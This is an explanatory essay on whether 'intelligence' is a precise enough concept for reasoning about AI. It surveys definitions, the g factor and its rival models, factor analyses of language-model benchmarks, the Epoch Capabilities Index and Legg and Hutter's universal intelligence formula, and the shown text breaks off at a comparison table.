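# Defining intelligence, and whether the concept is precise enough to reason about artificial intelligence

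## What the dispute over the word "intelligence" is about

In ordinary speech, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, when John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop. McCarthy was looking for funding and did not try to define the word, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out. Half a century later, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) remarked that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" before proposing a mathematical measure of it. People still use the word when they argue about how capable AI systems are, why they succeed and what they will do next. Critics reply that the concept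 is too crude to support such arguments.

Much of the present argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that engineers shape by adjusting a great many numbers rather than by writing rules for it to follow. They train it on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and often train it further to reason and use tools. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A language model acts as an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Definitions of AGI differ, and some disputes over whether it has arrived are about which definition to use.

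### Ranking, explaining, predicting

People use the word "intelligence" to rank systems, as when someone calls one model more intelligent than another. They also use it to explain success, as when someone says a model solved a problem because it is intelligent, and to predict, as when someone reasons that a more intelligent successor will manage what present models cannot. The objection that the word is "too crude" means something different for each use, but it always involves two systems that get the same label and differ in the respect that matters for that use.

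Suppose two models tie on a benchmark of law and programming questions, but one is strong in law and the other in programming. The tie doesn't help someone who needs a programmer, and a different mix of questions could put either model ahead. Or suppose both models produce the same correct proof, but one saw it in its training text and the other worked it out. Calling both intelligent doesn't explain how each produced the proof, and if "intelligent" just means "solves problems like this one", it only repeats the observation. Prediction becomes difficult when two models do equally well on familiar tasks but only one does as well on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen describes models that solve research-level mathematics problems but also assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Newer models may well no longer make this mistake. Still, it is safe to infer that a human mathematician can compare two decimals,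 and the same inference has failed for some language models.

Nguyen traces much of the public disagreement to this merging of separate things. One team that studied GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, thought it could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton holds that today's language models are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are less smart than a house cat, and other critics, who care most about efficiency, see little reason to call the models intelligent at all. On Nguyen's reading, the four parties are judging performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency under a single term, and separate words would help. Separate words would not settle the whole dispute, because LeCun's complaint includes the factual claim that the systems cannot plan or reason well, which people could go on disputing in any vocabulary.

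Some crude concepts become exact, so crudeness alone is not a reason to give up a concept. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch, which can mislead. On a cold day, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Thermometers first let people order objects consistently, and then measure temperature as a number. Physicists later linked that number to the motion of molecules. We can now use temperature for all three purposes: to order objects from cold to hot, to help explain why ice melts, and to predict when water will boil at a known altitude.

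The concept of phlogiston, by contrast, did not last. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of this substance from the burning material. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if something is leaving them, and chemists abandoned phlogiston after Antoine Lavoisier explained combustion as combination with oxygen. They kept the old theory's grouping of burning with rusting and breathing, which was correct. A concept can therefore be wrong about a cause and still group things correctly. Critics suspect something similar of the g factor, the common factor that statisticians extract from positively correlated scores on different mental tests.

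Nguyen doubts that "intelligence" will ever work in AI as "mass" and "charge" do in physics, since people keep revising its meaning as new systems appear. Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, concludes that psychologists need not treat human intelligence as a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature, as gold does. If they are right, "intelligence" seems unlikely to become a precise scientific term the way "temperature" did. The word may still be useful for less exacting purposes, just as "weed" is useful to gardeners even though weeds are not a natural kind.

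### How experts have defined it

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published fourteen leading investigators' views on what intelligence is. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, most of them equated it with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman of Stanford named abstract thinking, others named the ability to learn or to adapt, and some added qualities outside the intellect, such as perseverance. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko write in *Applied Intelligence* that there seem to be as many definitions as experts, but that two themes recur: learning from experience and adapting to the environment.

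Edward Thorndike's contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* bears most directly on the three jobs. He kept ranking and a limited kind of prediction but gave up explanation. He wrote that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-place numbers in the head will not be the best at verbal puzzles. When the task or the material changes, the correlation between the two sets of scores never reaches 1.00, the value for perfect agreement, and he expected the same even of children with identical training. He therefore wanted psychologists to limit their claims for a test to its "actual demonstrated power of prophecy". A twelve-year-old's score would forecast his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines or crops less accurately, and his thinking about people perhaps less accurately still. Thorndike gave no figures for these differences. He granted that a boy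 near the bottom on the tests would rarely rise above average in any large area of mental activity, but he refused to infer from the score "some general power which resides in him" and determines how well he does at everything.

Two years later Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist, proposed that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* he started from regularities in the scores. Adults' scores barely change, while children's improve until about fourteen, with each child keeping roughly the same rank in their group. Sternberg and colleagues object that the definition is circular. They also complain that psychologists check new tests against old ones, so a test of something new looks worse because it is new. Sternberg has a broader theory of his own to promote, but this complaint doesn't depend on it. Terman (1921), who wrote the Stanford-Binet,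 the best-known scale in America, had already warned in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* against defining intelligence solely by the tests of a given scale.

In *What Is Intelligence?* (1986), Sternberg and Detterman repeated the exercise with twenty-four experts and compared the results quantitatively with those of 1921. The chapter titles show how widely the experts' approaches varied. Jacqueline Goodnow offered a social view of intelligence, Edward Zigler offered a developmental one, and Earl Hunt called his chapter "The Heffalump of Intelligence". Arthur Jensen put the word "definition" in quotation marks. Jensen's position changed considerably. Sternberg and colleagues report that he accepted Boring's definition in 1969. Elsewhere he called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance. By James Flynn's account, he also rejected the concept because there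 was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), by Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, Flynn considers this rejection a mistake. He wants definitions on two levels, one of them consisting of measured concepts that researchers can use to check what IQ scores predict.

In 1994 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson organised a statement, signed by 52 experts, that is the nearest thing to a consensus text. It calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. "Among other things" leaves the list open, and the definition does not weight the abilities, so it cannot be used to decide which of two people is more intelligent when one plans better and the other learns faster.

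*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists, and eighteen from AI researchers. Most fall into four categories.

- Test performance. Boring's definition is the pure case. An IQ score has a further limit here, since testers calculate it by comparing a person with others of the same age, and a language model has no age group.
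- Achieving goals. McCarthy's version is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".
- Learning. Walter Dearborn, in 1921, spoke of the capacity to learn or to profit by experience.
- Staying alive. Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities that people need for survival and advancement in a particular culture, Kevin Warwick of the mental ability to sustain successful life. Definitions by adaptation to the environment belong here when "adapt" has its biological sense, and under learning when it does not.

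This sorting is rough. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) uses six families, and one of them, the ability to predict, has no obvious place among these four. Still, it matters which family a speaker has in mind, because something can fit one family and not another. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can pass examinations and finish tasks without learning anything lasting from them. A bacterium finds food, avoids poisons and divides, but it would fail Terman's intelligence tests.

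Legg and Hutter are more hopeful about agreement. They argue that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", mean the same thing, and they condense them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their summary reflects their own field, AI, more than psychology. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers, including their own, but in only two of the thirty-five by psychologists. Boring's definition does not fit their summary at all.

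The first common feature they identify is that intelligence belongs to "an individual agent", and on this point the collection supports them. This is individualism about intelligence, the assumption that intelligence is a property of single minds and that researchers can study and measure it there. Anastasi and Howard Gardner mention culture, but in their definitions culture determines which abilities count, and the individual has them. The language doesn't require this assumption, since people also speak of the intelligence of groups and find this meaningful.

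### When a definition is good enough

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced many competing definitions of probability, much as there are seventy candidate definitions of intelligence. He thought it misguided to ask which one was correct. He called his task explication, which meant replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. In the passages that Chen quotes, Carnap says an explication can be more or less satisfactory, but it makes no good sense to call it right or wrong. He gave four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (useful for stating many general laws), and be simple.

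The criteria can conflict, and when they did, Carnap accepted less similarity to the everyday concept. Everyday speakers once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could say more with it. Carnap split the concept of probability in two, since some people meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and others meant a relative frequency in the long run. He argued that no wider concept covers both. "Intelligence" could be split too, and Nguyen's call for separate words amounts to a proposal to do so. Exactness alone is easy to achieve. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which would rank people exactly, but by running speed instead of intelligence.

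In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang adapts the four criteria to AI. He first separates dictionary definitions, which summarise how people use a word, from working definitions, which specify how a researcher will use it. For Wang, a working definition of intelligence is similar enough if it fits an ordinary human being, does not rule out animals and machines in advance, and excludes a program that merely sorts a list. It is exact if it avoids terms such as "mind", "thinking" and "consciousness", unless the researcher defines those too. The 1994 statement fails on this criterion. A definition is fruitful if it gives a system's builders a clear goal and shows them which human features they may leave out. Simplicity matters because a simpler concept is easier to use. Wang's own candidate is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He admits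 that the final choice is a compromise and that each researcher weighs the criteria subjectively, so two people can accept all four and choose different definitions.

Wang has also changed the meaning of fruitfulness, from producing laws, as Carnap intended, to guiding a research project. A definition can guide a laboratory for years without yielding one reliable generalisation about intelligent systems. An exact definition that stays close to ordinary use may be enough for ranking. Explanation and prediction need fruitfulness in Carnap's sense, and Chen concedes that people can judge this only afterwards, by what scientists have done with the concept. Some arguments may need no explication at all, if every step still holds after the writer replaces "intelligence" with the particular ability in question.

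### The use of the concept to rank people

Of the three jobs, ranking has the worst record. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines how people have used the concept, rather than what intelligence is, and argues that they used it to justify power. Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule and those without it were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years Europeans prized piety and inheritance above mental ability, but the argument regained favour from the seventeenth century, as republicans sought an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers sought an excuse for conquest. Francis Galton set out in 1869 to show that mental ability is hereditary, and he also coined the word "eugenics".

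The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first recognisably modern test in 1905 to find children who needed special education. He did not design it for fine rankings, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement adapted it for ranking. Terman, who published his version in 1916, predicted that testing would uncover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War his circle tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank "races", with the Nordic at the top. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. By then, Cave writes, it had contributed to segregation and to much stricter immigration laws.

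This history is good reason to be suspicious of anyone who infers a group's worth from test scores, and to ask who chose the tasks. It does not show that the scores predict nothing. Cave writes that the ideological use "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no side on the science of general intelligence. Objections to the science have to be about its methods. In the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence*, Serpico reports one that many critics share. Psychologists built IQ tests to predict success at school, so it is partly unsurprising that they do, and the correlation can hide psychological and economic reasons for the success.

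Cave's remarks on AI divide in the same way. He quotes a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave answers that intelligence tests leave out creativity, wisdom, leadership and much else, and that the sentence is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. This is a sound objection to explaining civilization by intelligence, and it does not depend on anything Galton did. Cave also suggests that affluent white men fear superintelligent machines because people like them have long claimed the right to rule on grounds of superior intellect. He offers this as a line of enquiry, and it may be true, but the machines could still be dangerous even if it explains who is worried. Cave does not want to retire the word, a proposal he calls quixotic.

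## The g factor in people and in language models

The scientific case for treating intelligence as a single quantity rests on a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. He compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively, meaning that children who did well on one tended to do well on the others. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and the weakest pair, music and pitch, at 0.40. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it in nearly every set of mental tests since.

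Spearman's explanation was that each mark depends on a general ability, which he called g, plus an ability specific to the subject and some noise. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the algebra in his Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, *Factor Analysis* (2010). Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same result for all three splits, because each product contains the same four loadings. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

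Spearman concluded that a single general factor must exist. Shalizi calls this a logical fallacy, since other arrangements of causes produce the same equality between products of correlations. The equality also failed in larger sets of tests, so Louis Thurstone and later psychologists added factors for narrower groups of abilities. In most modern accounts, g is the largest factor or the top of a hierarchy of factors.

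### How to extract a general factor

Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, and that each is scaled so that its scores have a variance, a measure of their spread, of 1. The total variance of the four tests is then 4. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each has the same weight, ½. Multiplying every entry in the four-by-four table of correlations by ½ × ½ and adding the results gives the variance of the sum. The table has four 1s on its diagonal and twelve 0.5s elsewhere, which add up to 10, so the variance of the sum is a quarter of 10, or 2.5.

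The first component therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%, and the other three account for 12.5% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25%.

Factor analysis proper separates the variance a test shares with the others from the variance specific to it. It gives each of these four tests a loading of 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and g then accounts for 50% of the variance instead of 62.5%. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests, and would be only 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5. Percentages from different studies are therefore only loosely comparable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

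### The same table without a common cause

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi argues that positive correlations between tests guarantee a general factor, whatever causes them. So g need not be a quantity in the head that raises every score, such as the mental energy Spearman suggested, or the processing speed, working memory and brain size suggested by later psychologists. Shalizi had a computer generate a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. In his first table, one test fitted badly, and dropping it raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%. This adds weight to the complaint by Sternberg and colleagues that psychologists check new tests against old ones, because a field that keeps only the tests that agree will find a stronger g.

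The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had devised a more instructive counterexample by 1914. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Every test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 500 abilities, so its variance is 500. Two tests will have about 250 abilities in common, so their covariance, the variance they share, is about 250, and their correlation is about 250 divided by 500, or 0.5. The overlap varies a little by chance, but most pairs of tests would correlate at between 0.47 and 0.53. This gives the same table as the worked example, and the first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance, yet no single ability accounts for more than one five-hundredth of the variance in any score. Spearman's equal products also very nearly hold when tests draw on different fractions of the pool.

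Thomson chose the abilities with a deck of cards and rolled 5,220 dice to give them values. In 1916 he printed two tables of correlations, one of them without any general factor, that differed by an average of 0.016. He estimated that a researcher would need more than 1,000 cases to reduce the sampling error to that level. In the Carnegie Mellon notes, Shalizi repeats the exercise by computer with 200 simulated studies, each with 50 people, eleven tests and 500 abilities. The usual test of fit rejected the one-factor model about as rarely as it would have if the model had been true.

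Other evidence can count against Thomson's model. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas Thomson's model seems to predict a general decline. These objections kept the model unpopular for decades, until *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived it. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain.

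Tredoux (2025) is less impressed with Thomson's model, arguing in *A Gaggle of g's* that it amounts to a restatement of Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. He also notes that Thomson never claimed it accurately described the mind. Tredoux has a point about ranking people, since both models give each person one number. But the models predict different effects if someone changed one of the causes. Raising Spearman's g would raise every score, while improving a few of Thomson's abilities would raise scores only on the tests that use them.

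Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, offered a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. Better short-term memory helps a child to find better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that live together. If xᵢ is the current level of ability i, it grows at the rate

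dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Without the sum, the ability would grow at a speed that depends on aᵢ and level off at Kᵢ, a limit that stands mainly for biological constraints. The sum adds the help that it gets from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which means that each ability ends at its own limit plus a small share of the level of every other ability.

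The Amsterdam team simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, drawing every limit independently so that nobody started with a general talent. The abilities ended up uncorrelated when M was zero, but when every M was 0.05 they correlated at close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. The team got much the same result when they simulated the conventional picture of g, with no mutual help and with limits that correlated at 0.5. Under mutualism, two people can reach the same overall level for different reasons, such as a high limit on memory for one and on language for the other.

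The model also fits Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that children's test scores in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their scores at eighteen. In the equations, a child's starting levels and speed of growth don't affect the levels the abilities finally reach, so very early scores should predict little. None of this proves that children develop this way, but it shows that a single factor can appear in the scores without a single cause producing it.

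### Reification and prediction

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, which here means treating a statistical summary as a real thing that causes what it summarises. Psychologists now distinguish psychometric g, the summary, from psychological g, the supposed cause. The summary is well established. Gould's charge holds against anyone who infers the cause from the correlations alone, because Thomson's abilities and the Amsterdam equations produce the same correlations without such a cause. The charge does not show that the cause doesn't exist. Shalizi concedes that his own statistical arguments don't show this either, although he rejects g on other grounds.

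Defenders of g reply that it predicts outcomes regardless of what causes it. Krakauer considers it a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. g also depends little on the choice of tests. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a set of tests that Kyllonen designed from a theory of how people process information. The general factor from these tests correlated at 0.994 with the general factor from the American armed forces' aptitude tests, which were not based on such a theory.

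This is a good defence of g for ranking and prediction, but not as an explanation. In Thomson's model, a person's total score over many tests approaches the total of all their abilities. Two large sets of tests would therefore agree almost perfectly, and both would predict success in any job that draws on the same abilities. Thomson tested children on a vast scale. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than one million tests in a single year. He evidently thought he could use the scores without believing in the single cause Spearman proposed, much as Thorndike wanted psychologists to claim only that a test could predict.

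### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models, with benchmarks in place of tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a few dimensions capture most of the differences in scores among about 100 public models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between those benchmarks was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, alongside a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought the scores justified the term "achievement", meaning what a model has learned, rather than "intelligence".

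More recent studies report different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, including general language understanding and truthfulness. However, the researchers chose to extract eight and then rotated them, redistributing the shared variance among the factors to make each one easier to interpret. As Shalizi's lecture notes explain, a rotated solution fits the data exactly as well as the original. Rotation can therefore make a general factor disappear without any change in the scores, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

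Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on fourteen benchmarks, but 58% of the entries were missing. Only nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Much of this could be because newer models are better at everything, so he removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, which lowered the share to 77%. Only one component was larger than expected from randomly shuffled data.

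Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as laboratories stopped following one recipe of larger models and more data. Each period included only seven models, so he calls his conclusions provisional. For models after September 2024 he gives 64% on four benchmarks, but there were only four models, too few to test this.

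His further claim, that the models trade one skill against another, is weaker than it looks. After he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to almost zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more interesting because it may be a sign of narrower abilities under the general factor.

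### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The idea is similar to factor analysis, but the method is different. Ho, Denain and colleagues explain that a single benchmark can separate models only for a while, because bad and terrible models both score 0%, while very good and superb ones both score 100%. Epoch therefore needs a way to link old benchmarks to new ones.

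The method gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, as Epoch AI defines it, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score 73% and a model 10 points below it 27%. Because many models have taken several of the benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. Chess ratings are interdependent in much the same way, since players are rated by their results against other rated players. Before the calculation, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts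 as zero, and corrects for benchmarks with known errors.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. In September 2026 Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Its 17-point lead over GPT-5 is nearly as large as the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

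The index assumes a single dimension, so it is not evidence that there is one. A model that is strong in programming and weak in science gets a middling score, and so does a model that is average at both. When Epoch AI launched the index, it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would show how much a ranking depends on the choice. Epoch writes that on steep benchmarks "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". The word "intelligence" is harmless here, because the sentence would mean the same with "a few extra index points" instead. But it would be circular to say that GPT-6 Astra does well on the benchmarks because its index is high, since Epoch calculated the index from those results.

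### From a factor to general intelligence

Shalizi's example of cars fits language models well. He analysed ten attributes of cars and found that the leading factor correlated positively with price, weight, engine size, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy. This factor separates big cars from small ones. Language models also vary widely in size and in compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, or adjustable numbers, scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ruan and colleagues concluded that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

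*From Benchmarks to Skills* gives evidence against this, at least for model size. For seven of its eight factors, extra parameters made little difference, and models did well when their training data and design matched the skill. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of compute, because a small model can train for much longer on much more text. Krakauer's correction for release dates does not remove the effect of compute, because laboratories release cheap and expensive models in the same month, and the expensive ones tend to be better at most things.

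If compute does explain the factor, then the factor has a common cause, unlike the one in Thomson's example, but that cause is the laboratory's budget. A larger budget could improve a hundred separate skills in a model without giving it a general ability that they all depend on, just as a richer school can have better teachers in every subject.

Shared training is another possible cause. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, which has no close parallel in the testing of people. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further, stating as a theorem that the factor in language models comes from training data, architecture, prompts and the way models split up text, and has nothing in common with human g. The paper's formula lists these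 four influences without working out how much each contributes, so it is better to treat the claim as a hypothesis.

Even a general factor with a well-understood cause would describe differences across a population, not how any one member works. A thousand identical copies of a model would all get the same scores, so there would be no factor, however much each copy could do. Twenty weak models whose scores ranged from 5% to 15%, in the same order and with the same gaps on every benchmark, would have a perfect general factor, although none of them would be good at anything. Researchers have also reported a comparable factor, called c, in the scores of teams, which have no single brain that could contain it.

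Krakauer therefore seems to measure the wrong thing when he proposes that progress towards AGI should appear as one component coming to dominate the table of correlations. People who ask whether a system has the breadth of human ability want to know how well it does on each kind of task. One proposed AGI score at least addresses that question by adding up a model's results on ten abilities, which requires no correlations.

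The factor is still useful for limited predictions. A new model that does well on nine benchmarks will probably do well on a tenth of the same kind. The case for human g also rests on its ability to predict how people do at school and at work. Comparable evidence for language models would show that the factor predicts success at jobs that nobody had turned into a benchmark. Another question is whether to test models with tools. Krakauer's core benchmarks were meant for models without them, but many models now use search engines and can run their own programs. He compares testing models without tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down.

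## Legg and Hutter's formula, and whether any mind is general

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale on which a person, a dog and a chatbot could each have a score, unlike IQ scores and g factors, which depend on comparisons within a group. They defined intelligence in one sentence, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and translated that definition into mathematics phrase by phrase.

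### From the sentence to the formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses an action from a fixed list, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the player does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time. A player who notices that the coins are biased may do better by changing the guess.

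Legg and Hutter treat achieving goals as collecting reward, but which agent has collected more can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails 900 to 936. Discounting later rewards would settle such comparisons, but someone would have to choose the discount rate. Legg and Hutter avoid this by allowing only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, however long the interaction lasts. The total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, written V, therefore lies between 0 and 1.

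The "wide range of environments" is every such environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In a typical intelligence test question, the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter conclude that preferring the simpler pattern is part of being intelligent, and they want agents that do so to earn more reward on average.

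Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a few instructions can print it. A long irregular string has a high complexity, because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. K(μ) is the complexity of a description of the environment μ. The program must run on some computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, and they use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

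The universal intelligence of an agent, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments μ. In words, the formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight of that environment, and adds up the results.

The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program would score higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, since this earns it some reward in a great many environments. A version that remembers two steps instead of one would score higher still. They are less sure about people, but suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because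 much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses.

AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged across the hypotheses according to their weights. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this as combining two theories. Decision theory determines how to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies the probabilities when they are not. Hutter argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

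No program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for any other agent. A program can get closer and closer to the score without knowing how close it is, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test on this basis is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but mathematicians still know from the definition what their tests are meant to detect. This is a reasonable defence, provided that there is one definite quantity for the tests to approach.

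### A different machine can reverse the ranking

K depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Legg and Hutter consider this harmless. One universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so even a small change in K can greatly change the weight given to an environment.

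Suppose environment A rewards an agent for changing its action every turn, and environment B rewards it for repeating the same action. On one machine, the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 5 bits long. On a second machine, the lengths are swapped. The first machine gives A a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 1/32. One agent, the switcher, gets a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, so its score on the first machine is 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or 0.231. The table gives the other scores.

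| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Repeater | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

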